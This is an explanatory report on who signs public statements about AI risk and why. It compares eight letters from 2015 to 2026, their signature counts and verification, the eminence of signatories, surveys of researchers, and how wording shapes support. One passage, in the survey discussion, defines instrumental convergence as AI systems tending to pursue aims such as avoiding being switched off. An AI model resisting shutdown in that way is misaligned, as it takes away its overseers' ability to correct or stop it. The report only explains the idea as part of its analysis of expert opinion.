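# Who signs public statements on AI risk, and why

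## The main public statements on AI risk since 2015

Since 2015, researchers, company executives, politicians and celebrities have signed public statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The dangers range from mass unemployment to human extinction, and the requests from more research to an outright ban. Eight statements are central to this history. Four of them appeared between October 2025 and July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute backed five of the eight.

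### Basic terms

Organisers publish an open letter with the names of the people who endorse it, and usually address it to governments, companies or the public. A typical example, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's most capable model.

A position statement is a short open letter that states a belief or priority without proposing a particular policy. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A person can sign it and still oppose any given law or treaty.

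A campaign is organised activity over months or years to achieve a stated change, by means such as lobbying, advertising, petitions and protest. The group ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, lists supporters and has a button for visitors who want to take action. A campaign can also include an open letter.

A statement's reach is the number of people who sign it or hear of it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has the greatest reach, with more than 130,000 signatories. A statement's status is its standing with experts and officials, which depends largely on who signed it. A statement by economists in July 2026 had only a little over 200 signatories on its first day, but sixteen of them were Nobel laureates.

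Advocacy means publicly urging a course of action, such as by signing a call for a prohibition. It differs from reporting findings or judging a risk, such as by estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Signatories and outsiders sometimes disagree about whether a signatory is judging a risk or engaging in advocacy. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the 2025 call, whose text contains the word "prohibition", he denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him describing it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

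### Organisers and leading signatories

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It has more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chairs it, and Anthony Aguirre is its chief executive. Besides circulating letters, FLI makes grants and advocates for policies, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules in the United States.

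The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks that aims to reduce society-wide risks from AI. CAIS lists its methods as research, field-building and advocacy in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed FLI's first letter in 2015, the CAIS statement in 2023 and the call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. Hinton, emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the Mila research institute, are the two most cited computer scientists. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and journalists often call Hinton a "godfather of AI". Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig of Google.

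### From research priorities to extinction, 2015–2023

The series begins on 11 January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute announced that leading AI researchers had signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a letter on the direction of their field. The signatories asked only for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and an attached document gave examples of possible research.

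*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter on its first day. They included all three founders of DeepMind and the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. When the AAAI's magazine printed the letter later that year, under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor put the total at nearly 7,000.

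The full list of signatories includes Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. It also includes several researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that worked on the long-term dangers of AI well outside the academic mainstream. No later statement among the eight drew signatories from so many parts of the field.

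The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) next statement, the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Participants drew up 23 principles on subjects including research funding, privacy, autonomous weapons and self-improving AI systems. One principle is that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, but most of the list concerns good conduct in general. CSER (2017) reported over 1,500 signatories by the end of January.

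The next statement came six years later, in March 2023, when FLI published its pause letter in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. The tone had changed. Signatories described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly by themselves. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported over 1,300 signatories in an early notice and named Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and Russell among them. The list eventually passed 31,000.

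CAIS published its one-sentence statement two months later, on 30 May 2023. It had over 300 signatories that day, according to Fortune (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as the chief executives of the three companies that CAIS counted as the top AI laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, so their leaders were endorsing a statement that the technology they were building might cause human extinction. CAIS noted that no leader from Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed.

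### Superintelligence and after, 2025–2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further than it had in 2023. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

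The launch relied on initial signatories, people an organiser recruits before publication so that their names appear on the list from the start. FLI recruited an unusual group that included Hinton, Bengio and Russell alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates.

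Fortune (2025) reported that the launch list had more than 1,000 names. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then opened signing to everyone and announced more than 15,000 signatures the same day. A later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety gave the figure as over 50,000, and FLI's site has since shown 134,015.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), FLI's next text, was aimed at organisations as well as individuals. It sets out shared principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. Forty-two organisations endorse it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Participants in the private meeting that led to the declaration told The Verge that Tegmark had invited them. Bannon, Beck, Rice and the businessman Richard Branson signed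 both the declaration and the superintelligence statement. FLI does not display a total for individual signatures.

Two statements followed in July 2026, neither from FLI or CAIS. On 13 July four economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, released a short text on the economic effects of AI. They thought AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed at launch, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Reuters counted fifteen laureates in a story published by The Express Tribune as *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026), and also named OpenAI's finance chief and Google DeepMind's chief scientist as signatories.

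Two days later, the list was approaching 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories came from across the profession's political range, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. The statement is a borderline case for this report because the risk it addresses is mainly job displacement.

In the other July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. The signatories wanted these tools because each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

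The list now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff from Google and Google DeepMind. Meta's presence is new. Dawn Song signed the CAIS statement in 2023 as a Berkeley professor and this one as a vice president for AI research at Meta.

In September 2026, individual researchers issued warnings without a text for others to sign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 24.1 million views when it appeared in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) on 10 September, so it probably reached more people than most open letters do.

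Paul Christiano, who signed FLI's 2015 letter as a graduate student and now works at Anthropic, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading AI scientists publicly backed him. The table below omits both Christiano's warning and the scientists' because neither has signatories to count.

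### The eight statements compared

Most of the signature lists stayed open after publication, so a count is hard to interpret without its date. FLI does not date its running totals, so this report gives the earliest possible date for each. FLI's site also lists some letters under dates that differ from their actual launch, such as 28 October 2015 for the January 2015 letter and 22 September 2025 for the superintelligence statement. FLI dates the pause letter to 22 March 2023, while Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March.

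| Statement | Date | Organiser | Request | Names at launch | Latest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Priorities letter | 11 January 2015 | FLI | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Over 70 (11 January 2015) | 11,251 (late March 2026 or later) |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | FLI | Develop AI under 23 principles | Over 1,500 (31 January 2017) | 5,720 (October 2025 or later) |
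| Pause Giant AI Experiments | March 2023 | FLI | Six-month pause on training the most powerful models | Over 1,300 (early count, undated) | 31,810 (late March 2026 or later) |
| Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | CAIS | Make extinction risk a global priority | Over 300 (30 May 2023) | CAIS lists names without a total |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | FLI | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Over 1,000 (22 October 2025) | 134,015 (late March 2026 or later) |
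| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | FLI, with a coalition | Keep humans in charge of AI | No public count of individuals | 42 organisations (2026, undated) |
| We Must Act Now | 13 July 2026 | Four economists, through Stanford's Digital Economy Lab | Prepare for AI's economic effects | Over 200 (13 July 2026) | Nearly 2,000 (15 July 2026) |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | US support for tools to pace automated AI research | Over 1,000 (July 2026, exact figure unknown) | 1,171 (2026, undated) |

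The longest lists of signatories are often not the most eminent. The superintelligence statement has more than a hundred times as many names as *Pacing the Frontier*, but FLI named no executive of a frontier AI company in its launch announcement. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' list, has several near the top. The economists had sixteen Nobel laureates among some 200 signatories, while FLI had five among more than 1,000.

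Hinton and Bengio are exceptions, since they signed the longest list of all. The 2015 letter is another, because thousands of people signed it, including most of the leading figures in the field. No organiser has since attracted both to the same degree. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the CAIS statement when it had a few hundred names, but none of them is among the prominent signatories that the IET and FLI named for the two longest lists.

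## What a list of signatories measures

A headline such as "more than 1,000 experts sign" can refer to four quantities: how many people signed, what share of everyone eligible they make up, how eminent they are, and how much press coverage they got. A list that is high on one is often low on another. Tens of thousands of people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but almost anyone with an email address could, so their share of those eligible is close to zero and uninformative. About 1,300 people from a handful of companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so one can at least estimate their share.

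The number of signatories is a poor measure of attention, as Jacob Coxon's case shows. Coxon, then at Anthropic, appears well down the launch-day list of 1,134 signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*. Within two months, Coxon's resignation post on X had drawn millions of views.

### Checking that the names are real

Organisers collect names through open sign-up, where anyone can fill in an online form, or verified invitation, where the organiser approaches people or confirms each signature with the signatory before publishing it. Many statements combine the two, listing invited names at the top and the public below.

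The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had trouble with open sign-up when it released its pause letter in March 2023. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that, before the press embargo lifted, the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list, which also included the rapper Ja Rule. Altman's name was the strangest, because it implied that the head of OpenAI wanted his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting.

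More false names turned up after publication. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, lists China's president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun among about 1,800 signatories. LeCun, who had signed FLI's 2015 letter, said on Twitter that he did not support this one. Readers of the forum LessWrong caught some of the fakes. One commenter on *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* pointed out that the supposed Xi Jinping had misspelled "People's Republic of China". Another, who had helped build an earlier petition site, suggested that someone check the emails of well-known signatories first, which the commenter thought would delay those names by 6 to 48 hours.

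A handful of fakes among 1,800 names hardly alters the count, but it makes the list a less reliable sign of eminent support, because pranksters pick famous names and readers look at those first. Waiting a day or two to check signatures can lose some attention, since most of it comes at launch, but that loss seems small compared with the damage from a news story about forged signatures.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now has stricter rules. It puts every published signature through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a member of its vetting team. It reserves the label "verified" for people whom it has contacted directly or who have publicly declared that they signed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed the signatories of its 2023 extinction statement by email or personal contact. A reply to an email proves that somebody controls the address, which is good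 evidence of identity if the address belongs to a university and weak evidence if it is a free account. Personal contact is stronger evidence, but it is practical for a few hundred names and not for seventy thousand.

Anonymous signatures raise a different difficulty, because outsiders can't check them and have to trust the organisers. Of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 gave their names and 267, nearly a quarter, appeared only as "Anonymous" with an employer, perhaps to avoid trouble at work. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) describes the signatories as "verified" without giving the method. Anonymous signatures still add to the total and to a company's share, but they add nothing to the eminence of the list, even if some of the people behind them are senior.

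### How the counts grow

News reports gave very different totals for the number of people who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700, Fortune reported more than 1,000, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported more than 2,000. The reporters probably checked the list at different hours, since FLI was announcing over 15,000 by that evening.

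The rise continued for about another week. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found 32,214 names within days of the launch. CAIS then reported over 50,000. FLI titled its next newsletter on the count *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, although the text gives "almost 65,000". FLI also told readers there that they had three weeks left before a deadline of 21 November, so the newsletter must date from about the end of October. The list had therefore grown more than ninetyfold from AFP's figure in nine or ten days.

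Later counts are hard to reconcile. On 26 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute showed 71,390 signatures on the statement's own website, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The undated 134,015 on its main website may be more recent, or may include people who signed elsewhere. The 71,390 is the latest figure with a firm date. If it is comparable with the October figure, about nine-tenths of the signatures came in the first ten days, and fewer than 7,000 people signed in the following nine months. A total like that mostly reflects the publicity at launch and is a poor guide to whether support has grown since.

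The pause letter collected signatures over a longer period. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 by 31 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810.

*Pacing the Frontier* could not grow in this way because only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) gives the same launch-day total as the copied list. The site showed 1,171 names the next day and 1,273 on 30 July. By early August the software developer Simon Willison was quoting 1,324, an increase of 17% over the launch-day total in five days.

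When a count was taken therefore matters as much as its size. On their first mornings, the superintelligence statement and *Pacing the Frontier* each had about a thousand names. Today the superintelligence statement has more than fifty times as many as *Pacing the Frontier*, even by the lower of FLI's two figures. Most of that gap exists because the two had different rules about who could sign.

### The share of employees who signed

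On the evening *Pacing the Frontier* launched, the AI researcher Andrew Trask tried to calculate what share of each company's staff had signed it. He divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of staff LinkedIn showed for it. thezvi reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
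|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The signature counts are slightly rough because Trask searched the web page for each company's name, which counts some people twice. One engineer's entry, for instance, reads "Google DeepMind, Google". The copy of the list from the same day has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Those numbers give shares of 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%, so the double counting makes little difference.

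The staff totals are a bigger problem. LinkedIn counts people whose profiles say they work at a company, so it misses employees without profiles and includes former employees who haven't updated theirs, along with some contractors. These errors are likely to be largest at companies that hire fast, as all of these do. If a third of the 5,567 people listed under Anthropic did not work there, its share would be nearly 15%.

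Google's figure is also flawed because the signatories and the employee count cover different groups of people. The count of 10,219 is far too small for Google as a whole and must refer mainly to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but the 199 signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. The share among DeepMind's own staff could therefore be somewhat below 1.9%. Alphabet, Google's parent, employs well over 150,000 people, so the share of its whole workforce is around one in a thousand.

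Researchers can presumably judge the risk better than sales staff, so one might prefer to count only them. That would mean removing the non-researchers from the signatures, who include at least one recruiter and one account executive. But many signatories give no job title, and those at Anthropic and OpenAI who do often give only "Member of Technical Staff", so nobody can work out a reliable figure for researchers from the public list.

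Despite all this, Anthropic still ranks ahead of OpenAI. Its share is about three times OpenAI's, so to close the gap, LinkedIn would have to overstate OpenAI's staff by a factor three times as large as it does Anthropic's. Google's place is less certain. Trask left out Meta, which had 62 signatories at launch, and Mowshowitz noted that xAI, which had become part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

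Although only 4% signed, the first four names on the list are all chief scientists or the equivalent. Mowshowitz said that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed, and thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff. If he is right, the share among senior staff partly reflects how hard the organisers tried to recruit them.

### Measuring eminence

Organisers usually show that signatories are eminent by listing their honours. In its press release for the 2023 statement, CAIS mentioned three Turing Award winners and people who wrote standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. It also named people behind well-known systems, such as David Silver for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. These claims are all easy to check, and most concern AI.

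A prize is weaker evidence of expertise outside the field it was awarded in. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuse Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to gain power. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. All four have won the highest prizes in their disciplines, but only Pearl won his for work on AI. The others may well have thought hard about the subject, but their prizes are not evidence of that.

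The number of eminent signatories also grows much more slowly than the total. FLI's superintelligence statement had five Nobel laureates at launch and eight at the end of October, while the total rose from about a thousand names to about 65,000. Almost everyone added after the first day was a member of the public.

Citations allow a more systematic comparison, and the best-known attempt comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020, two groups of scientists published opposing statements. Signatories of the Great Barrington Declaration wanted people at low risk to resume normal life while society protected the vulnerable, which signatories of the John Snow Memorandum rejected as dangerous and unworkable. Journalists often described the Great Barrington signatories as a fringe. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist and prominent critic of lockdowns, tested that description in *Citation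 impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow signatories for COVID-19 strategy* (2022).

Ioannidis looked up the original key signatories of each text, 47 for Great Barrington and 34 for John Snow, in Scopus, a database of scientific publications. He scored them with an index that combines citations with a scientist's position in the list of authors. He found that 21 of the 47 Great Barrington signatories (45%) and 15 of the 34 John Snow signatories (44%) were among the most cited in their own field, either over their whole career or in 2019. He also drew a random sample of 30 scientists from each of the longer lists, and found five top-cited scientists in the Great Barrington sample and three in the John Snow sample.

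The key signatories of the John Snow Memorandum were more visible on Twitter than those of the Great Barrington Declaration. In April 2021, all 34 key John Snow signatories had personal accounts, compared with 19 of the 47 for Great Barrington. Ten of the John Snow group had more than 50,000 followers, as did three of the Great Barrington group. Ioannidis suggested that this difference had made the memorandum look like the dominant view among scientists.

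Ioannidis expressed the imbalance with the Kardashian index, which the biologist Neil Hall had proposed in 2014. It divides a scientist's actual number of Twitter followers by the number expected from their citations, which Hall estimated as F = 43.3 × C^0.32, where C is the number of citations. A scientist with 10,000 citations and 50,000 followers would score about 60, because the formula predicts about 825 followers. Hall had meant the index largely as a joke about scientific celebrity, and critics such as the surgeon David Gorski objected that Ioannidis was using satire as a serious measure against his opponents.

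The objection is fair, but the citation figures do not depend on the index. Their weakness is that the key signatories came from 30 scientific fields, and being highly cited in one of them does not prove that someone knows how to manage an epidemic. The organisers had also chosen these people, so the two groups' equally impressive records show that both positions had eminent supporters, but not which position most experts held. Ioannidis could therefore undermine the claim that Great Barrington was a fringe view without establishing that it was not a minority view.

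### What the press adds

Coverage depends heavily on who signs, but the names that attract journalists are not always the ones that influence experts. AFP's report on the superintelligence statement opened with Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, and mentioned Geoffrey Hinton two paragraphs later. FLI's newsletter listed the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, The Guardian and The Washington Post among the outlets that covered the statement. Such a list gives some idea of reach, but it doesn't show how many people read the stories or what they took from them.

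Some of the coverage is unwelcome. The Reuters story on the pause letter was about four AI experts who were concerned that the letter cited their work. Other stories can misrepresent what the signatories want. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, reported that leading staff were urging the US government to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the tools to do so, but a reader of the headline would have thought that its more than a thousand signatories were calling for a slowdown.

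### From signatures to expert opinion

Even readers who have the text of a statement can infer only a minimum level of support from its signatures. If 546 of 5,567 employees sign and all of them mean it, at least 9.8% of employees support the statement. The other 90.2% may agree, disagree, have no opinion or never have seen it, so support could be anywhere from 9.8% to nearly 100%. Counting everyone who didn't sign as an opponent would place support at the bottom of that range without any evidence.

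Signatures are not independent either. People sign because a colleague did, or because someone they admire is at the top of the list. At Anthropic, the chief executive and several co-founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. By a standard formula in survey statistics, n people whose answers have a correlation of ρ with each other provide as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With 500 people and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about ten. Nobody has measured the correlation among signatories, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the five-hundredth signature from one office adds much less information than the first.

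People can also sign the same text with different beliefs. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that survival requires coordinating to slow down. His colleague Dean Ball, who also signed, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slower pace would be necessary, but that there should be a plan for it. The list is good evidence that both men want the tools, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how many employees want a slowdown.

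A list of eminent signatories is much better at disproving the claim that no serious expert holds a view than at showing how common the view is. Geoffrey Hinton's signature alone is nearly enough to disprove that claim. Surveys of AI researchers try to measure how common the view is by asking people who did not volunteer.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest such survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran for the research group AI Impacts in late 2023. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, a response rate of about 15%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This concern is too widespread to be a fringe view, but it falls well short of the consensus a reader might infer from the CAIS list.

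A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), is more informative about why answers differ. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (10%). Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his own LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only around 9% worked on AI safety.

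Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined this as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. An organiser could probably get many of these people to sign a mild statement about taking the risk seriously, and a critic could get some of them to sign a letter against alarmism.

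Opinion also varied by occupation. Respondents rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 to 5, where 5 is strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is wide, but the safety researchers' average is imprecise because the sample included at most ten or so of them. The gap matters for reading signature lists because safety researchers are the people organisers of AI-risk statements find most easily.

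Some people may also not sign because they don't know the arguments. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off, and it is central to many arguments about catastrophic risk. People who don't know the idea are unlikely to sign a statement that rests on it, but they haven't rejected it.

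Surveys also miss the views of people who don't respond. Field's 77% is about 85 people, or 8% of the 1,090 he emailed, which is no higher than the share of Anthropic's staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Support among everyone he emailed could be anywhere from 8%, if all those who ignored his email disagreed, to 98%, if they all agreed. People who care about AI risk may be more willing to answer questions about it, which would raise the result. But surveys have a great advantage over petitions because they also count people who disagree.

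The surveys have also aged. Grace and colleagues collected their answers about two and a half years before employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Field warned that results from only a few years ago may no longer hold, because AI and opinions about it change quickly. Researchers who thought in 2023 that the danger was remote have since watched AI take over much of the programming at the leading companies. Some have probably changed their minds, but neither survey can show how many.

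## How the wording decides who signs

Field's results suggest that many researchers would sign a mild text about catastrophic risk and refuse a stronger one. Between 2023 and 2026, many of the same people faced roughly that choice when organisers asked them to sign four very different texts: the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement, the Statement on Superintelligence and *Pacing the Frontier*. The comparison makes a poor experiment because AI and the signatories' jobs changed from one text to the next, but there is a clear pattern among the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three signed a statement of belief about the danger, one signed a request for preparation, and none appears to have signed a demand to stop.

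### What each text asks a signatory to accept

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) pause letter demanded a six-month halt, starting "immediately". By a rough count, the letter contains eleven separate requests, including safety rules that outsiders would audit, new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic content. It also contains a line about decisions that "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which probably made tech leaders less willing to sign.

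The CAIS statement expresses a belief about priorities in 22 words. Its signatories don't ask anyone in particular to do anything, and they don't commit to a date or a probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) again demanded a halt, this time by prohibiting a kind of AI that didn't exist yet. Companies could keep selling and improving ordinary AI products. The statement's short preamble lists concerns including people losing their economic value, lost civil liberties, national security and extinction. A trade unionist and a retired general can therefore sign it for different reasons, which may be why Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both did.

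In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked for tools to be prepared for pacing automated AI research, on the conditional grounds that society "may need the option to buy time".

The disagreement about timing goes back to an OpenAI statement that FLI quoted in the pause letter. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to accept outside review and limit the growth of their computing power. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." Three years later OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as a company, and again wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". OpenAI had been willing to discuss a later limit all along, and the employees were the first of these organisers to ask only for that.

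### Seven people and four lists

The table covers seven people across the four texts. Three are the academics who have signed most often, three were chief executives of leading companies in 2023, and the seventh is Dean Ball, a policy writer who attacked the 2025 statement and signed the 2026 one.

| Person | Pause letter, March 2023 (halt) | CAIS statement, May 2023 (belief) | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 (halt) | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 (preparation) |
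|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Ineligible |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Ineligible |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | Ineligible |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign | Signed | Declined | Eligible, not named at launch |
| Dario Amodei | No signature known | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed | Probably declined | Eligible, not named at launch |
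| Dean Ball | No signature known | No signature known | Opposed it publicly | Signed |

The evidence for some of these entries is stronger than for others. Mila announced Bengio's signature on the pause letter, and Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* names Russell among the signatories. Fortune (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Hinton among the prominent people who did not sign that letter but later signed the Center for AI Safety statement. It also mentions Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, but not her brother Dario. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, noted that few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter, and a signature from the head of one would have been news. Ball's blank entries for 2023 don't mean that he refused to sign, since there is no evidence that anyone asked him.

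The evidence on the chief executives in 2025 comes from Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI. He wrote that he had personally offered the statement to every chief executive of a US frontier AI company and that none of them chose to sign. He also mentioned an employee who would have signed but feared the professional consequences. Altman and Amodei are clearly among the chief executives he meant, but he may not have counted Hassabis, who ran a London laboratory with an American owner.

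Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so the academics' absence is not evidence about their views. Altman and Hassabis could have signed, as Amodei did, but neither is named on the launch-day copy. Some well-known people joined later, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

People can also agree with a statement and still not sign it. Altman didn't sign, but the day after the launch he told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The wording probably wasn't his reason for not signing.

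Hinton's signatures are a reason not to read too much into the wording. He did not sign the pause letter in March 2023 but signed the milder CAIS statement in May. His employer explains the difference at least as well as the demand for a pause does. He worked at Google in March and had left by the end of May so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. In 2025 he signed a call for a prohibition, so he does not sign only mild texts.

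The wording probably did matter in Altman's case. He complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He had a point, because the letter contains no test of whether a new system is "more powerful than GPT-4". Yet two months later he signed a single sentence with no technical content. Fortune's reporter noticed this too, and remarked that the new text at least dropped the contentious pause. Altman wanted nuance in a text that would have stopped his company's next training run, but he didn't need it in a statement of priorities that nobody would have to apply.

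### Why Dan Hendrycks wanted one sentence

Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, kept the statement short. He told Roose that CAIS hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message". He hoped to unite experts who were worried about AI in general but disagreed about which risks were most serious and what to do about them. He said many of them had voiced their concerns only in private.

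Adding clauses to a statement can quickly reduce the number of people who sign it. Suppose that 1,000 people sympathise with a statement, that 80% of them accept any given clause, and that a person signs only if they accept every clause. If objections to different clauses are independent, 1,000 × 0.8^k people sign a text with k clauses. One clause leaves 800 signatories, three leave 512 and five leave 328. Eleven clauses, roughly the number of requests in the pause letter, leave 86, and Hendrycks's thirty would leave about one.

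Real objections are correlated, since someone who dislikes a government moratorium will often dislike new regulators too. If the same 200 people objected to every clause, 800 would sign however many clauses there were. In principle, each clause could instead put off a different 200 people, in which case three clauses would leave 400 signatories and five would leave none. Objections to AI policies tend to overlap, so the true figure for five clauses is probably well above 328.

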